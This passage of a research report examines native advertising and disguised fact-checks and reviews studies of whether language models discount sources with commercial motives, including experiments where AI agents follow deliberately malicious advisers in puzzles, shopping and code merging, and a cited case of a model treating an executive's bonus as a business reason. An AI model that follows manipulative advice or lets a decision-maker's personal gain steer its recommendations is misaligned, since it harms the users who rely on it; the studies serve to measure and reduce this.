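The logo's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A logo may also confuse readers. In an experiment with 343 participants, *The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles* found that a logo made readers more likely to recognize the article as advertising, but also more likely to mistake the label for a separate display ad.

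Wojdynski and Evans found that the label's wording had a larger effect. Readers were seven times as likely to recognize the ad when the label used the word "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used a phrase like "brand voice" or "presented by". The label's position also mattered. Only 40 percent of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, where publishers usually put it, while 90 percent looked at one in the middle and 60 percent at one at the bottom. Perhaps people go straight to the headline and skip whatever is above it.

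People can see a label without understanding it. Fortune (2014) reported that when the company Contently surveyed 542 people about the words "Sponsored Content", half thought they meant that a sponsor had paid for the article and influenced it. A fifth thought an editorial team had produced it with the sponsor's money, and 18 percent thought the sponsor had merely paid to have its name next to it. Fuller labels may help. The Native Advertising Institute's *Study*, which showed 453 news readers a native ad for bottled water, found better recognition with labels that explained who had written the ad or how such ads support the website.

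The law requires clear disclosure but doesn't fully specify how to provide it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires "clear and conspicuous" disclosure of commercial content, according to Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*, yet publishers label native ads in many different ways. The European Union's rule also depends on whether the trader has made the payment clear. The evidence above suggests that a grey "partner content" label does little to make it clear. Even when the label said "paid advertisement from" and named the sponsor, 88 percent of readers didn't realize they were reading an ad, or at least could not say afterwards that it was one.

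These rules also depend on someone having paid for publication, so they barely cover a government that runs its own fact-checking site, like War on Fakes.

### Does noticing change what readers believe?

Readers who recognize a native ad think less of those involved. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, these readers rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among readers who saw the ad but didn't recognize it. Amazeen and Muddiman found the same pattern for the credibility of the article itself. They also found that a label made no difference when readers didn't register it. The idea of a change of meaning predicts these results.

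Suspicious readers may be both quicker to spot an ad and harsher in their ratings, so a link between the two doesn't show that spotting an ad lowers ratings. Researchers can't randomly assign people to notice an ad, but they can randomly assign who sees a disclosure label. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers and found that disclosure lowers credibility and worsens attitudes to the brand.

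*The "Future of Energy"?* (Amazeen, Sovacool and colleagues, 2025) used a real, misleading ad to test whether readers who recognize advertising also stop believing its claims. ExxonMobil's "The Future of Energy" appeared on the *New York Times* website in 2018, as part of a campaign for which the company paid the newspaper $5 million. The ad promoted ExxonMobil's research on making fuel from algae. Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions* gives one misleading example from the ad, which said the company would be able to produce 10,000 barrels of algae fuel a day by 2025. That would have been only 0.2 percent of ExxonMobil's refinery capacity, and in 2023 the company announced that it was ending its investment in algae. The ad didn't mention ExxonMobil's plans for fossil fuels. Like Fennmoor's article, it contained real facts but left out those readers needed to put them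 in proportion.

The 1,045 US participants fell into five groups. A control group saw neither the ad nor any message about it. The other four saw the ad as a post in a simulated social media feed:

- with no label and no warning;
- with the label "Paid Post by ExxonMobil";
- after an inoculation message;
- after the inoculation message and with the label.

The inoculation message was an invented social media post attributed to António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general. Boston University's two accounts of it differ. Gold writes that it reminded people to be wary of online misinformation, while according to the other account, it explained how energy companies use native ads. It may have done both, but the difference matters because readers given only a general reminder have to work out much more for themselves than readers told about the technique they are about to see.

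The label made participants more than twice as likely to recognize the ad, although most people still found it hard to tell the ad from news. But participants who saw the label were just as likely as those who didn't to agree that "companies like ExxonMobil are investing heavily in becoming more environmentally friendly". In Gold's article, Amazeen says that disclosures helped people recognize advertising but didn't help them recognize that the material was "biased and misleading".

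The inoculation message worked better on beliefs, though it removed only part of the ad's effect. People who read it first were less likely to agree with the ad's claims than those who saw the ad without it, but still more likely than the control group, who had never heard of the algae project.

This result may mean that people need to know what a label implies before it can affect their judgment. People can learn from an inoculation what companies tend to do with the space they pay for, while the label shows only that ExxonMobil paid. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) gives this reading some support. In that experiment, a label increased people's distrust of brand-related content more when it came with a forewarning.

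Warnings don't always work, though. Amazeen and Muddiman told some participants that someone other than the publisher had funded the article they were about to read. This raised the share who said the page contained advertising from 25 to 40 percent, but some participants pointed to banner ads that didn't exist. The warning had no detectable effect on how persuasive they thought the article was meant to be, or on whether they would buy the ice cream. No group read the warning before an ordinary article, so it may just have made people more likely to say they saw advertising, whether or not there was any.

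The ExxonMobil experiment has a similar gap. Every ad it showed was misleading, so lower agreement was always an improvement. If people had read Guterres's warning before Fennmoor's accurate sentence about boiling water, they might have believed that sentence less too.

### The same warning in the wrong hands

Besides a warning, an inoculation usually includes a refutation of the misleading argument or an explanation of the tactic. *Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends inoculation partly because it can teach people to see through manipulation in general, without a separate debunking for each topic.

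A disguised fact-check has the same two parts. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, the researchers warned participants that "some politically-motivated groups use misleading tactics to try to convince the public" that scientists disagree about climate change. Without the word "climate", that sentence could open an article by War on Fakes. The researchers' warning is honest because scientists do agree, but readers can't learn that from the sentence itself.

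If a warning from Guterres can make people doubt the next thing they read, a warning from Fennmoor might likewise make them doubt the water utility's accurate annual report. Amazeen and colleagues didn't test this, but their result makes it plausible. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* mentions that people who were suspicious of the US government's reasons for invading Iraq were less likely to keep believing false reports about the war after they were retracted. Suspicion helped people reach the truth in that case, but suspicion of an honest source would presumably lead them away from it.

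### Using these figures to judge a language model

The 9 percent recognition rate for the Bank of America article comes from people who weren't told to look for advertising and had to remember the page after doing something else, so comparing it with a language model's accuracy when asked "Is this advertising?" would be unfair. It is better compared with how often a model mentions the sponsor when a user asks only for a summary. For the direct question, Hyman and Franklyn's 37 percent is a closer comparison.

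People and models also receive articles in different forms. A pale grey label above the headline is easy to miss, and 60 percent of the readers in Wojdynski and Evans's study never looked at the top of the page for it. In plain text, a label is the same few words whether it was printed in grey or in a red box, and a language model processes all of them. But sometimes the model never gets the label because whoever copied the article left it out. Gold notes that articles shared on social media often lose the label too. A fair test would show people and models the same page, or give both the same plain text.

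The figures also may not apply to other articles, because most of these experiments used only one native ad each, on subjects like mobile banking or ice cream, and none used a debunking. Most of the experiments are around ten years old. Readers may have become better at spotting such ads since then, or the ads may have become harder to spot.

Still, the experiments suggest that if a chatbot summarises a native ad and leaves out the sponsor, the omission is easy to overlook, because the user probably wouldn't have noticed the sponsor on the original page either. Even mentioning the sponsor isn't enough if people respond to a chatbot's remark as they did to ExxonMobil's label.

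A proper human baseline for disguised fact-checks would need new data. Researchers would have to show people the same disguised and honest fact-checks they give the model, and ask what people noticed before asking whether the text was an advertisement. They would also have to count how often people mistake honest fact-checks for advertising, since a fifth of the readers in Amazeen and Muddiman's study saw advertising on a page that had none.

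## Do language models trust a message less when its author stands to gain?

Language models can trust a recommendation less when told what the recommender earns from it. In short invented scenarios, several older models did this in roughly the way a sensible listener would. The pattern nearly vanished when researchers used real sponsored videos.

Motivational vigilance is psychologists' term for the ability to adjust trust in a message to the speaker's intentions and incentives. It is separate from judging whether the speaker knows the subject. Fennmoor, the invented filter company, may know plenty about lead and still want to sell pitchers to people who don't need them.

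### Advice and overheard answers

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on motivational vigilance. The simplest compared deliberate advice with information the speaker never meant to pass on.

Two players looked at images of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more there were of one colour than the other. Player 1 had easy images and Player 2 had hard ones with the same answers. After making a guess, Player 2 saw either Player 1's advice or, secretly, Player 1's actual answer, and could then revise. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles.

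An adviser may have a reason to mislead, especially in versions of the game where only the more accurate player won a reward. Both models moved less toward advice than toward spied answers, and they moved less when the players were competing. People in the original game also moved slightly less toward advice (34 percent of the way) than toward spied answers (37 percent).

Telling the models to reason step by step made them trust Player 1 more in general. In three of four cases, they then moved more than 60 percent of the way, far more than people did.

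### What a rational listener would conclude

For the next experiment, Wu and colleagues needed a standard for how much trust is reasonable. They took a mathematical model of listening from earlier psychological work by Oktar, one of the team, and others. It assumes that a speaker weighs two things when deciding what to recommend:

joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

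The listener's reward is what the listener gains or loses by following the recommendation. The speaker's reward is what the speaker gets out of it, such as a commission. λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a speaker who cares only about their own reward to 1 for one who cares only about the listener's.

Speakers tend to say whatever brings the higher joint reward, assuming the listener will believe them. A vigilant listener therefore considers how likely the speaker would have been to recommend the product if it were a bad buy.

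Suppose a filter pitcher is worth +1 to a home that needs one and −1 to a home that doesn't, and a reader thinks the two equally likely. The speaker can recommend the pitcher or say nothing, which is worth 0 to everybody. If the joint reward of a sale is R, let the chance of a recommendation be e^(2R) / (e^(2R) + 1), where the 2 sets how consistently speakers follow their interests. (All these numbers are made up.)

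| Speaker | λ | Speaker's reward for a sale | Joint reward if the home needs it / doesn't | Chance of recommending it if the home needs it / doesn't | Reader's probability of needing it, after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 / −0.9 | 86% / 14% | 86% |
| Friend with a small commission | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 / −0.8 | 88% / 17% | 84% |
| Friend with a large commission | 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 / 0.1 | 98% / 55% | 64% |
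| Fennmoor | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 88% / 77% | 53% |

Again, the reader learns very little from Fennmoor's recommendation. The friend cares about the reader just as much in both rows, but a large enough commission makes even a friend's advice uninformative. A vigilant listener must therefore consider both benevolence and incentives.

### Friends, strangers and commissions

The second experiment applied this model to scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine. In each scenario, 16 speakers recommended an option. The speakers ranged in closeness from a stranger to a lover, and their incentives ranged from nothing to, for example, $1,000. After each recommendation, the language model rated how good the option was. In separate conversations, it rated how much it trusted each speaker and how attractive each incentive was.

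Wu and colleagues fed the trust and incentive ratings into the rational model. They then calculated the correlation between its predictions and the language model's ratings of the options, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. They also compared the ratings with those of human participants.

| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
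| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Newer models have since superseded all ten. The large general-purpose models did well and the small ones poorly. Oddly, the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer, fitted the rational model less well than the large models without this training.

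DeepSeek-R1's result also depended heavily on its role. When someone recommended the product to the model itself, its correlation was 0.79. When someone recommended it to a user whom the model was helping, the correlation was −0.14, so the model's ratings did not usefully reflect who was speaking or what they earned. People who paste an article into a chatbot put the chatbot in the helper's role. The researchers sampled reasoning models only 10 times per setting, against 40 for most others, and noisier ratings lower a correlation, but noise alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two roles.

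These correlations measure how consistently a model's ratings follow the rational model's, not how much it discounts less trustworthy sources. Suppose one model rates a product 80 after a friend's recommendation, 70 after a neighbour's and 60 after a well-paid stranger's, while another rates it 72, 71 and 70. Both have the same correlation with the rational model, although the second barely lowers its rating for the stranger.

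### Three hundred sponsored segments

A reader of "Tap water myths, debunked" isn't told that the author earns $100 per pitcher. The third experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They took sponsored segments from 300 randomly chosen YouTube videos, for products such as NordVPN and AG1 nutrition, and used GPT-4o to remove the brand and product names so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal.

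Each of the three language models answered under four versions of the prompt. Across these 12 combinations, the correlation with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The same language models had average correlations between 0.85 and 0.91 in the invented scenarios.

The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its "intentions and incentives". All 12 correlations rose, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. The highest correlation was GPT-4o's, which rose from about zero to 0.31 when it answered directly on a user's behalf. The rational model still accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings in that case.

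Wu and colleagues think everything else in a real transcript distracts the models from the speaker's motives. As evidence, they report a better fit for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. In one set-up, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the short transcripts and zero for the long ones. The pattern is slightly less uniform than they suggest, since both correlations were practically zero in two of the 12 comparisons.

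Part of the drop may have occurred because every segment in the collection was an advertisement. The speakers' incentives probably varied far less than when they ranged from nothing to $1,000, and a correlation shrinks when there is little variation. A transcript also contains information about the product, which a sensible listener would use but the rational model leaves out. So the low figures don't show that the models believed the advertisements. The gain from one added sentence is stronger evidence, because the segments stayed the same, and it indicates that the models could take motives into account better than they did by default.

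The task was also easier in one respect than spotting a disguised fact-check, because the researchers revealed the sponsorship deal by asking how much the channel gained from it.

### A stake mentioned in passing

Pradhan and Goley, whose workplace chats contained impossible statistics, also varied whether the chat hinted at a conflict of interest. Their test is the closest to Fennmoor's article among those in which researchers added or removed the conflict of interest itself.

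Researchers used an index to measure how far a model's estimate moved toward one source, the analyst. In one version, three sources put a company's customer retention at about 82 percent on average, and the analyst puts it at 49. The index is 0 if the model answers 82, 1 if it answers 49, and 0.5 if it answers halfway between them. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed the index by 0.018 on average, or about 0.6 of a percentage point in this example. If anything, the models relied on the analyst slightly more after the disclosure. Describing the analyst's method and results in plausible detail changed the index by 0.445, or about 15 percentage points.

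The disclosures were very oblique, so models may have missed the conflicts of interest rather than ignored them. For instance, a customer's favourable figure might come with the line "They came in on the B." A model would have to know that this means the customer had invested in the company's second big funding round, and then recognise that investors like high retention figures. Some of the lines hardly describe a conflict. In the public health scenario, one disclosure was that the analyst had presented the same model at a conference, which sounds more like a credential.

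The result is therefore weak evidence about how models treat conflicts of interest that someone states plainly. It is more relevant to Fennmoor's article, which also leaves the reader to work out the interest but openly displays the signs of careful evidence. When the researchers asked models which source they would rely on most, models chose the analyst in 76 to 100 percent of answers if the analyst gave a detailed method and impossible statistics, and in 7 to 36 percent if the analyst made only a bare claim.

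A model can also work out exactly who gains and still not treat it as a reason for caution. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines recommendations that affect an executive's pay. In one reasoning trace, a model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000, lift operating income just above its target and earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The model then considered the long-term costs. According to the paper, models can openly present such a bonus as a business reason for the decision, when they should set it aside.

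### Recognizing a cue and using it

Researchers can separate these two steps by measuring whether a model can identify a relevant fact about a source (cue recognition) and whether that fact changes its judgment (cue influence). Zhang and colleagues built 500 scenarios to measure both and tested 13 models on them.

In their test of track records, one source supports state A and the other supports state B. The better source has been right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in only four of eight. The researchers swap the two records and measure how the model's choices change:

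history-swap effect = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it

If a model chooses B in 30 of 100 scenarios before the swap and in 63 after it, the effect is 33 percentage points. These are the results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Recognized the better source | History-swap effect |
|---|---|---|
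| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

These models would rank equally on a test of recognition alone, but swapping the records completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices and left Qwen3.8-27B's unchanged.

If the records are a fair guide and only two states are possible, either the better source is right and the other wrong (7/8 × 4/8) or the reverse (1/8 × 4/8), so the odds are seven to one for the better source. A reader with no other information should side with it every time, which would give an effect of 100 points. However, Zhang and colleagues don't set a correct answer, and they warn that relying more on one cue won't always improve real-world decisions.

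They varied a source's track record but never its commercial interest, and the source of a disguised fact-check can have a good record and still stand to gain from misleading people. Fennmoor is right that boiling doesn't remove lead. If it corrects ten more errors of that kind, it will have an excellent record, and a model that relies on track record will then give more weight to its claim that everyone needs a filter, which is the claim its commercial interest gives the most reason to doubt. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score shows that it can use what it knows about a source, but not that it would discount a seller's claims. That ability might even make the model easier to persuade for a seller who first builds up a record of accurate corrections.

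The same study also tested whether models detect when several reports have one origin. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 5.7 points when a second speaker passed on the same report, and by 58.7 points when that speaker had a separate observation. Treating the two cases differently is sensible, and useful against a network like War on Fakes, with its sister channels. But the scenarios stated the shared origin explicitly, and propagandists don't.

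Additions to the prompt can sometimes strengthen a weak influence. The researchers tested several on three Qwen models. Restating the facts about the sources, which were already in the text, raised Qwen3.5-27B's history-swap effect from 1 point to 25.6. Presenting the same facts as an organized record made no reliable difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence to that record raised the effect to 64.4. Qwen3.6-27B reached about the same level. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never exceeded 1 point, although it identified the better source 87 percent of the time. As with the YouTube segments, the larger models made more use of information they already had when something drew attention to it.

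### Advisers who mean harm

Advice with a hidden purpose is a bigger problem for AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as shopping on someone's behalf. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow advisers who are trying to make them fail.

The first version of the study, from February 2026, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares and can easily get a box permanently stuck. One model played while another, which had the solution, gave advice under instructions either to help or to mislead the player. The study tested five models, including GPT-5, which solved every puzzle without advice, and Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 28 percent.

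Players that were good at the puzzle weren't always vigilant, even when the researchers warned them that their adviser might be deceiving them. They wrote longer reasoning when the advice was malicious, even when they went on to follow it. The bad advice affected their reasoning without necessarily changing their decisions, much as Qwen3.8-27B could name the better source and still ignore it.

A revised version tested six newer models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on the more realistic tasks of navigating websites, shopping online and merging code. All six were susceptible to malicious advice, yet they could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the results of following malicious advice at −0.47 on average, and those of following benevolent advice at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues attribute the failure to naive trust, and suggest that training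 models to satisfy users may have encouraged it.

The simpler of the two remedies they tried was a prompt warning the model that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and telling it to follow the recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was correct. This raised success under malicious advice by 18.1 points on average, though by less than one point in code merging.

The other was a "vigilance harness", a program that keeps the adviser's words away from the model making the decision. It works in four steps:

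1. One query reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends.
2. Another query, which never sees the advice, estimates how good the result of that action would be, from −1 to 1.
3. A third query, which sees neither the advice nor the estimate, picks an action of its own.
4. The program updates a score for the adviser's benevolence (λ again) and follows the advised action only if that score exceeds an estimate of the model's own competence, or if both actions are the same.

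The harness raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 points, about twice as much as the warning did. Both lowered success under good advice, the harness by 17.2 points and the warning by 15.6.

In the harness, the adviser's score starts at 0.5 and rises only to 0.62 after two pieces of advice that each look fairly good (0.5 on the scale). A model with an estimated competence of 0.9 will still overrule the adviser whenever they disagree, even though the adviser has been right so far. That makes sense if half of all advisers are saboteurs, but if most are honest, the model rejects a lot of good advice.

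Fennmoor is harder to handle than a saboteur because its advice about boiling is sound, and following its other advice costs a household some money but doesn't break anything. It is also harder to judge whether a home needs a filter than whether a move traps a box, because the answer may depend on pipes the model knows nothing about.

### What makes a web page convincing to a model

A chatbot that searches the web will often find Fennmoor's article along with a page that disagrees with it, and has to choose between them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied this choice in GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models, including LLaMA-2 Chat, all of which are now very old.

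The researchers collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages arguing each side. A model read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to answer from the text alone. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers then edited paragraphs to see what raised the win rate.

Relevance to the question mattered most. Putting "The following text is about the question:" and the question at the top of a paragraph raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had no effect on the win rate or lowered it slightly. The models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was were only weakly related to which paragraphs won, so a gap between their ratings and what influenced them was already visible.

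If models still give as much weight to a text's relevance to the query, the myths-and-facts format has an advantage. An article with the line "Myth: water within legal limits needs no filter" repeats almost word for word what a worried householder would type, while an honest report on water quality may never use similar wording.

The study didn't test how models treat sources with a stake in the answer, and the models saw no web addresses or publication dates. But its aspartame example includes such a source. The paragraph supporting "no", from a Reuters news story, quotes sweetener and beverage trade associations, which warn that a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency could mislead consumers. A reader can tell from the paragraph who is speaking. Wan and colleagues counted only which side won, so their results can't show whether any model gave the associations less weight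 because of who they were.

Later work has found that signs of authority do matter, at least in some settings. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) gave small open models false statements that contradicted their stored knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a claim such as "The grass is definitely purple" 90 percent of the time, but only 14 percent when the prompt called the same claim "an unverified rumor". First-person confidence made almost no difference, with "I am certain" working about as well as "I might be wrong".

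Shih and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that tracked how authoritative a claim sounded. Swapping its values between matched prompts reproduced 30 to 68 percent of authority's effect on the answer, depending on the model. In a different task, about states and countries, a similar pattern still revealed the claim's authority almost perfectly, but changing it at any single layer shifted the choice by less than 4 points. So a signal may be clearly present inside a model but have little effect on its answer.

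This and the large effect of a detailed method in the workplace chats both seem to conflict with the 2024 finding that references and tone hardly matter. The studies used different models, but they also used different tasks. Calling something a rumour tells a model directly how far to trust it, whereas the model has to infer this from a few references added to a web page. A disguised fact-check may well benefit from both kinds of cue, since its "false" label explicitly claims a fact-checker's authority and the page around it is full of sources.

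### When nobody states the interest

The rational model shows how much Fennmoor gains by staying hidden. Suppose a reader of the unlabelled article thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an independent reviewer wrote it and a 10 percent chance that a company like Fennmoor did. With the figures in the earlier table, the article's recommendation should raise the reader's probability of needing a filter from 50 to 81 percent. If the reader knew that Fennmoor had written it, the probability would rise only to 53 percent. Even a reader who thought the two authors equally likely would end up at 66 percent. The difference comes entirely from not knowing who wrote the article, rather than from careless reading.

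To do better, a language model has to work out from the text what the author stands to gain before it can allow for it. Fennmoor's article offers some clues: it names only one brand, names it at the point where a reader wants a solution, and never suggests a water test that might make the purchase unnecessary. A War on Fakes article offers fewer clues because it sells nothing, so a model has to infer the interest from which side the "truth" always favours. Detecting advertisements is a classification task with its own research, but a model that classifies an article correctly might still not change its advice.

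The evidence suggests that it often wouldn't. If asked, a current model would probably say that Fennmoor gains from the article, since the models above did well on most direct questions about sources and advice. But it might still recommend the pitcher to someone who only asked which one to buy. This prediction is based on related tasks, and the newest models could easily do better, because the YouTube test used models that are long out of date and GPT-6 Sol acted fully on the one cue that researchers gave it.

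Telling a model to consider the author's motives helped with the YouTube segments. But the agents given a similar warning also rejected good advice more often, and the workplace-chat models that had to verify statistics trusted valid ones less. An assistant with a standing instruction to suspect motives could doubt honest fact-checkers, who also have funders and also tell people they are wrong.

The vigilance harness suggests a more selective approach. A program could break an article into separate claims and have a model check each one without seeing the warnings, tone or brand name. That might separate the sound claim about boiling from the disputed one about legal limits and from the sales pitch. None of these studies tried this on a disguised fact-check, and a model that checks only the claims an article makes would miss what the article omits, such as the free water report.

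## Can software detect advertising written into ordinary text?

Software can find most advertisements hidden in ordinary text if they resemble the ones it was trained on. When advertisers change their style, the best detector still finds nearly all of the advertisements, but the weakest detectors miss about half. Nobody seems to have tested these detectors on an advertisement written as a debunking.

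### Advertorials on news sites

Papadogiannakis and colleagues searched for advertorials on 450 news sites drawn from web-traffic rankings for 59 countries. Between October 2024 and February 2025, their software visited each site five times from each of three locations, two in the European Union and one in the United States. It collected about 186,000 advertisement addresses. More than 10,000 of these, found on 193 of the sites, led to "problematic advertorials", meaning advertorials with signs of deception such as fake testimonials, hidden disclaimers or a suspicious web domain.

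The researchers detected advertorials in two stages. In the first, a program searched each landing page for HTML code and phrases typical of advertorials. The researchers manually reviewed the landing pages of 850 advertisements to identify this code, such as the code for blocks of customer reviews and for comment sections that imitate Facebook's. They also compiled 103 phrases from legal disclaimers in seven languages.

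The other stage examines the domain that hosts the article rather than the article itself. It gathers data from 19 security and reputation services, such as VirusTotal and ScamAdviser, and adds the size of the page. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicts whether the domain is suspicious. The method counts a page as a problematic advertorial only if it fails both checks.

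For the final evaluation, two reviewers labelled a fresh sample of 731 landing pages and found 229 advertorials and 502 ordinary advertisements. Every page that the method flagged was an advertorial (100 percent precision), but it found about 137 of the 229 (59.8 percent recall). The researchers accepted this trade-off because they wanted a prevalence figure they could defend as a minimum.

The software followed only links that ad-blocking lists had already identified as advertisements, so the 502 other pages were ordinary ads. Because the evaluation included no news articles, it can't show how often the method would mistake one for an advertorial. The method could still flag honest fact-checks despite its perfect precision in this evaluation.

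The recall figure may also be too high. After an earlier round of labelling, the reviewers said they had relied mostly on disclaimers, page layout, comment sections and customer reviews. The page check looks for much the same features, so both the reviewers and the software could miss an advertorial without them.

Even so, between 34.7 and 36.6 percent of the news sites, depending on the visitor's location, carried at least one advertisement for a problematic advertorial. These sites included The Guardian, Euronews and CNN. About 23 percent of sites headquartered in Europe carried one, compared with 43 percent in Asia and 42 percent in North America. Visitors from the United States encountered advertorials on 223 domains, while visitors from the two European locations encountered them on 93 and 88.

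### Health products and hidden disclaimers

Health was the most common subject, accounting for 44.5 percent of the advertorial domains but only 6 percent of the ordinary advertisements the researchers analysed for comparison. All the advertorials shown to visitors from the United States were in English. For visitors from the two European locations, 52 and 64 percent were in English, and most of the rest were in the local language.

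The advertorials contained more text than either ordinary advertisements or news articles. Their main text was typically easy to read, at about an American fifth- or sixth-grade level. The disclaimers were harder, at about an eighth- or ninth-grade level.

Many disclaimers were also hard to see. The typical one appeared 96 percent of the way down the page. About 69 percent of disclaimers and short labels used a font smaller than the page's median, and 42 percent of disclaimers had less contrast with the background than web accessibility guidelines require. The wording was often blunt, though, and one common disclaimer read "This website is an advertisement and not a news publication".

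Language models have no trouble reading pale grey text, but they may never receive a disclaimer at the bottom of a web page, because programs that prepare pages for them often remove the footer.

### What a model can't see in the text

A model given only an article's words has much less evidence than this detector. It has no information about the domain's age or reputation, although 56 percent of the advertorial domains were less than two years old. It also lacks the domain's home page, which in some cases was blank or belonged to an unrelated business such as an architectural firm. Nor can a single article show what is repeated across sites. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found an invented author whose name and photograph appeared on at least 11 domains, and identical threads of "user comments" on seven sites selling weight-loss products.

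An AI agent with web access could look up some of these facts. But that wouldn't help much with "Tap water myths, debunked", because Fennmoor's article appears on the magazine's own site. Readers don't reach it through an advertisement, so the crawler would never have collected it. The page check would find no disclaimer or fake comments, and the domain check would show only an established magazine. The researchers excluded paid articles that news outlets publish as part of their own content, and left detecting them to future work.

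War on Fakes would escape detection for similar reasons, since it publishes on its own sites and doesn't sell anything. The method is good at catching ads for miracle cures on recently registered domains, but its prevalence figures don't measure how common disguised fact-checks are.

### Sponsored posts and videos

Social media posts have less page structure for a model to use, and many sponsored posts carry no label. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites a study of YouTube and Pinterest in which only about 10 percent of affiliate content, which earns its creator a commission on sales, had any disclosure. Another study estimated that 17.7 percent of influencers' posts without a sponsorship declaration were sponsored.

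Simple rules can find posts with a coupon code or the hashtag "#ad" but work poorly when influencers leave these out. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) used language models to decide whether a post was advertising and to justify the decision under advertising law. According to *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026*, the models did markedly worse on ambiguous posts and misidentified the most cues when the advertising was hidden. Disguised fact-checks are also hidden advertising, so models may struggle with them too, although an influencer's caption is much shorter than an article.

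Advertising seems to be easier to detect in videos. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* also mentions research in which GPT-4o detected sponsored segments in YouTube videos with high accuracy. But a model that can detect a sponsored segment doesn't necessarily discount it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o's product ratings barely reflected what the channel stood to gain.

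Researchers have also trained classifiers on podcast transcripts, but that work predates current language models. A newer competition, ChildSafeAds, covers YouTube videos that children watch. ACL's *Call For Interest* describes it as the first benchmark to combine detecting commercial content with assessing whether it complies with EU advertising law.

### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

The most systematic tests of detection from text alone use chatbot answers. Webis, a group of researchers at several German universities, ran them to learn whether software could block ads that a chatbot writes into its replies. For *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), the group imagined a search engine that sells space in its answers and uses a language model to write the ads, and built a first dataset of such answers.

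*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger 2025 version, whose creators sent 9,062 mostly commercial questions to Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat and collected 30,731 answers. They then used language models such as GPT-4o to insert advertisements into some of the answers, based on real products and selling points from another search engine's sponsored results. This added 13,996 answers with advertisements, bringing the total to 44,727.

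In an example from Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, a user asks for a budget-friendly cold brew coffee maker, and the chatbot recommends three. The inserted advertisement begins after the last recommendation, with a question about whether the user would also like to enjoy cold brew on the go. The next two sentences promote a tea company's bottle and its "stylish blue color".

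Advertising in ChatGPT began in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, a month after Heineking and colleagues wrote that chatbots carried no advertising yet. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. These advertisements may be easier to recognize than the Webis ones. One format OpenAI introduced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) has product images and buttons, and Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *NaiAD* that current systems often add banners or sponsored links to an answer rather than working the advertisement into the text.

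### The 2025 competition

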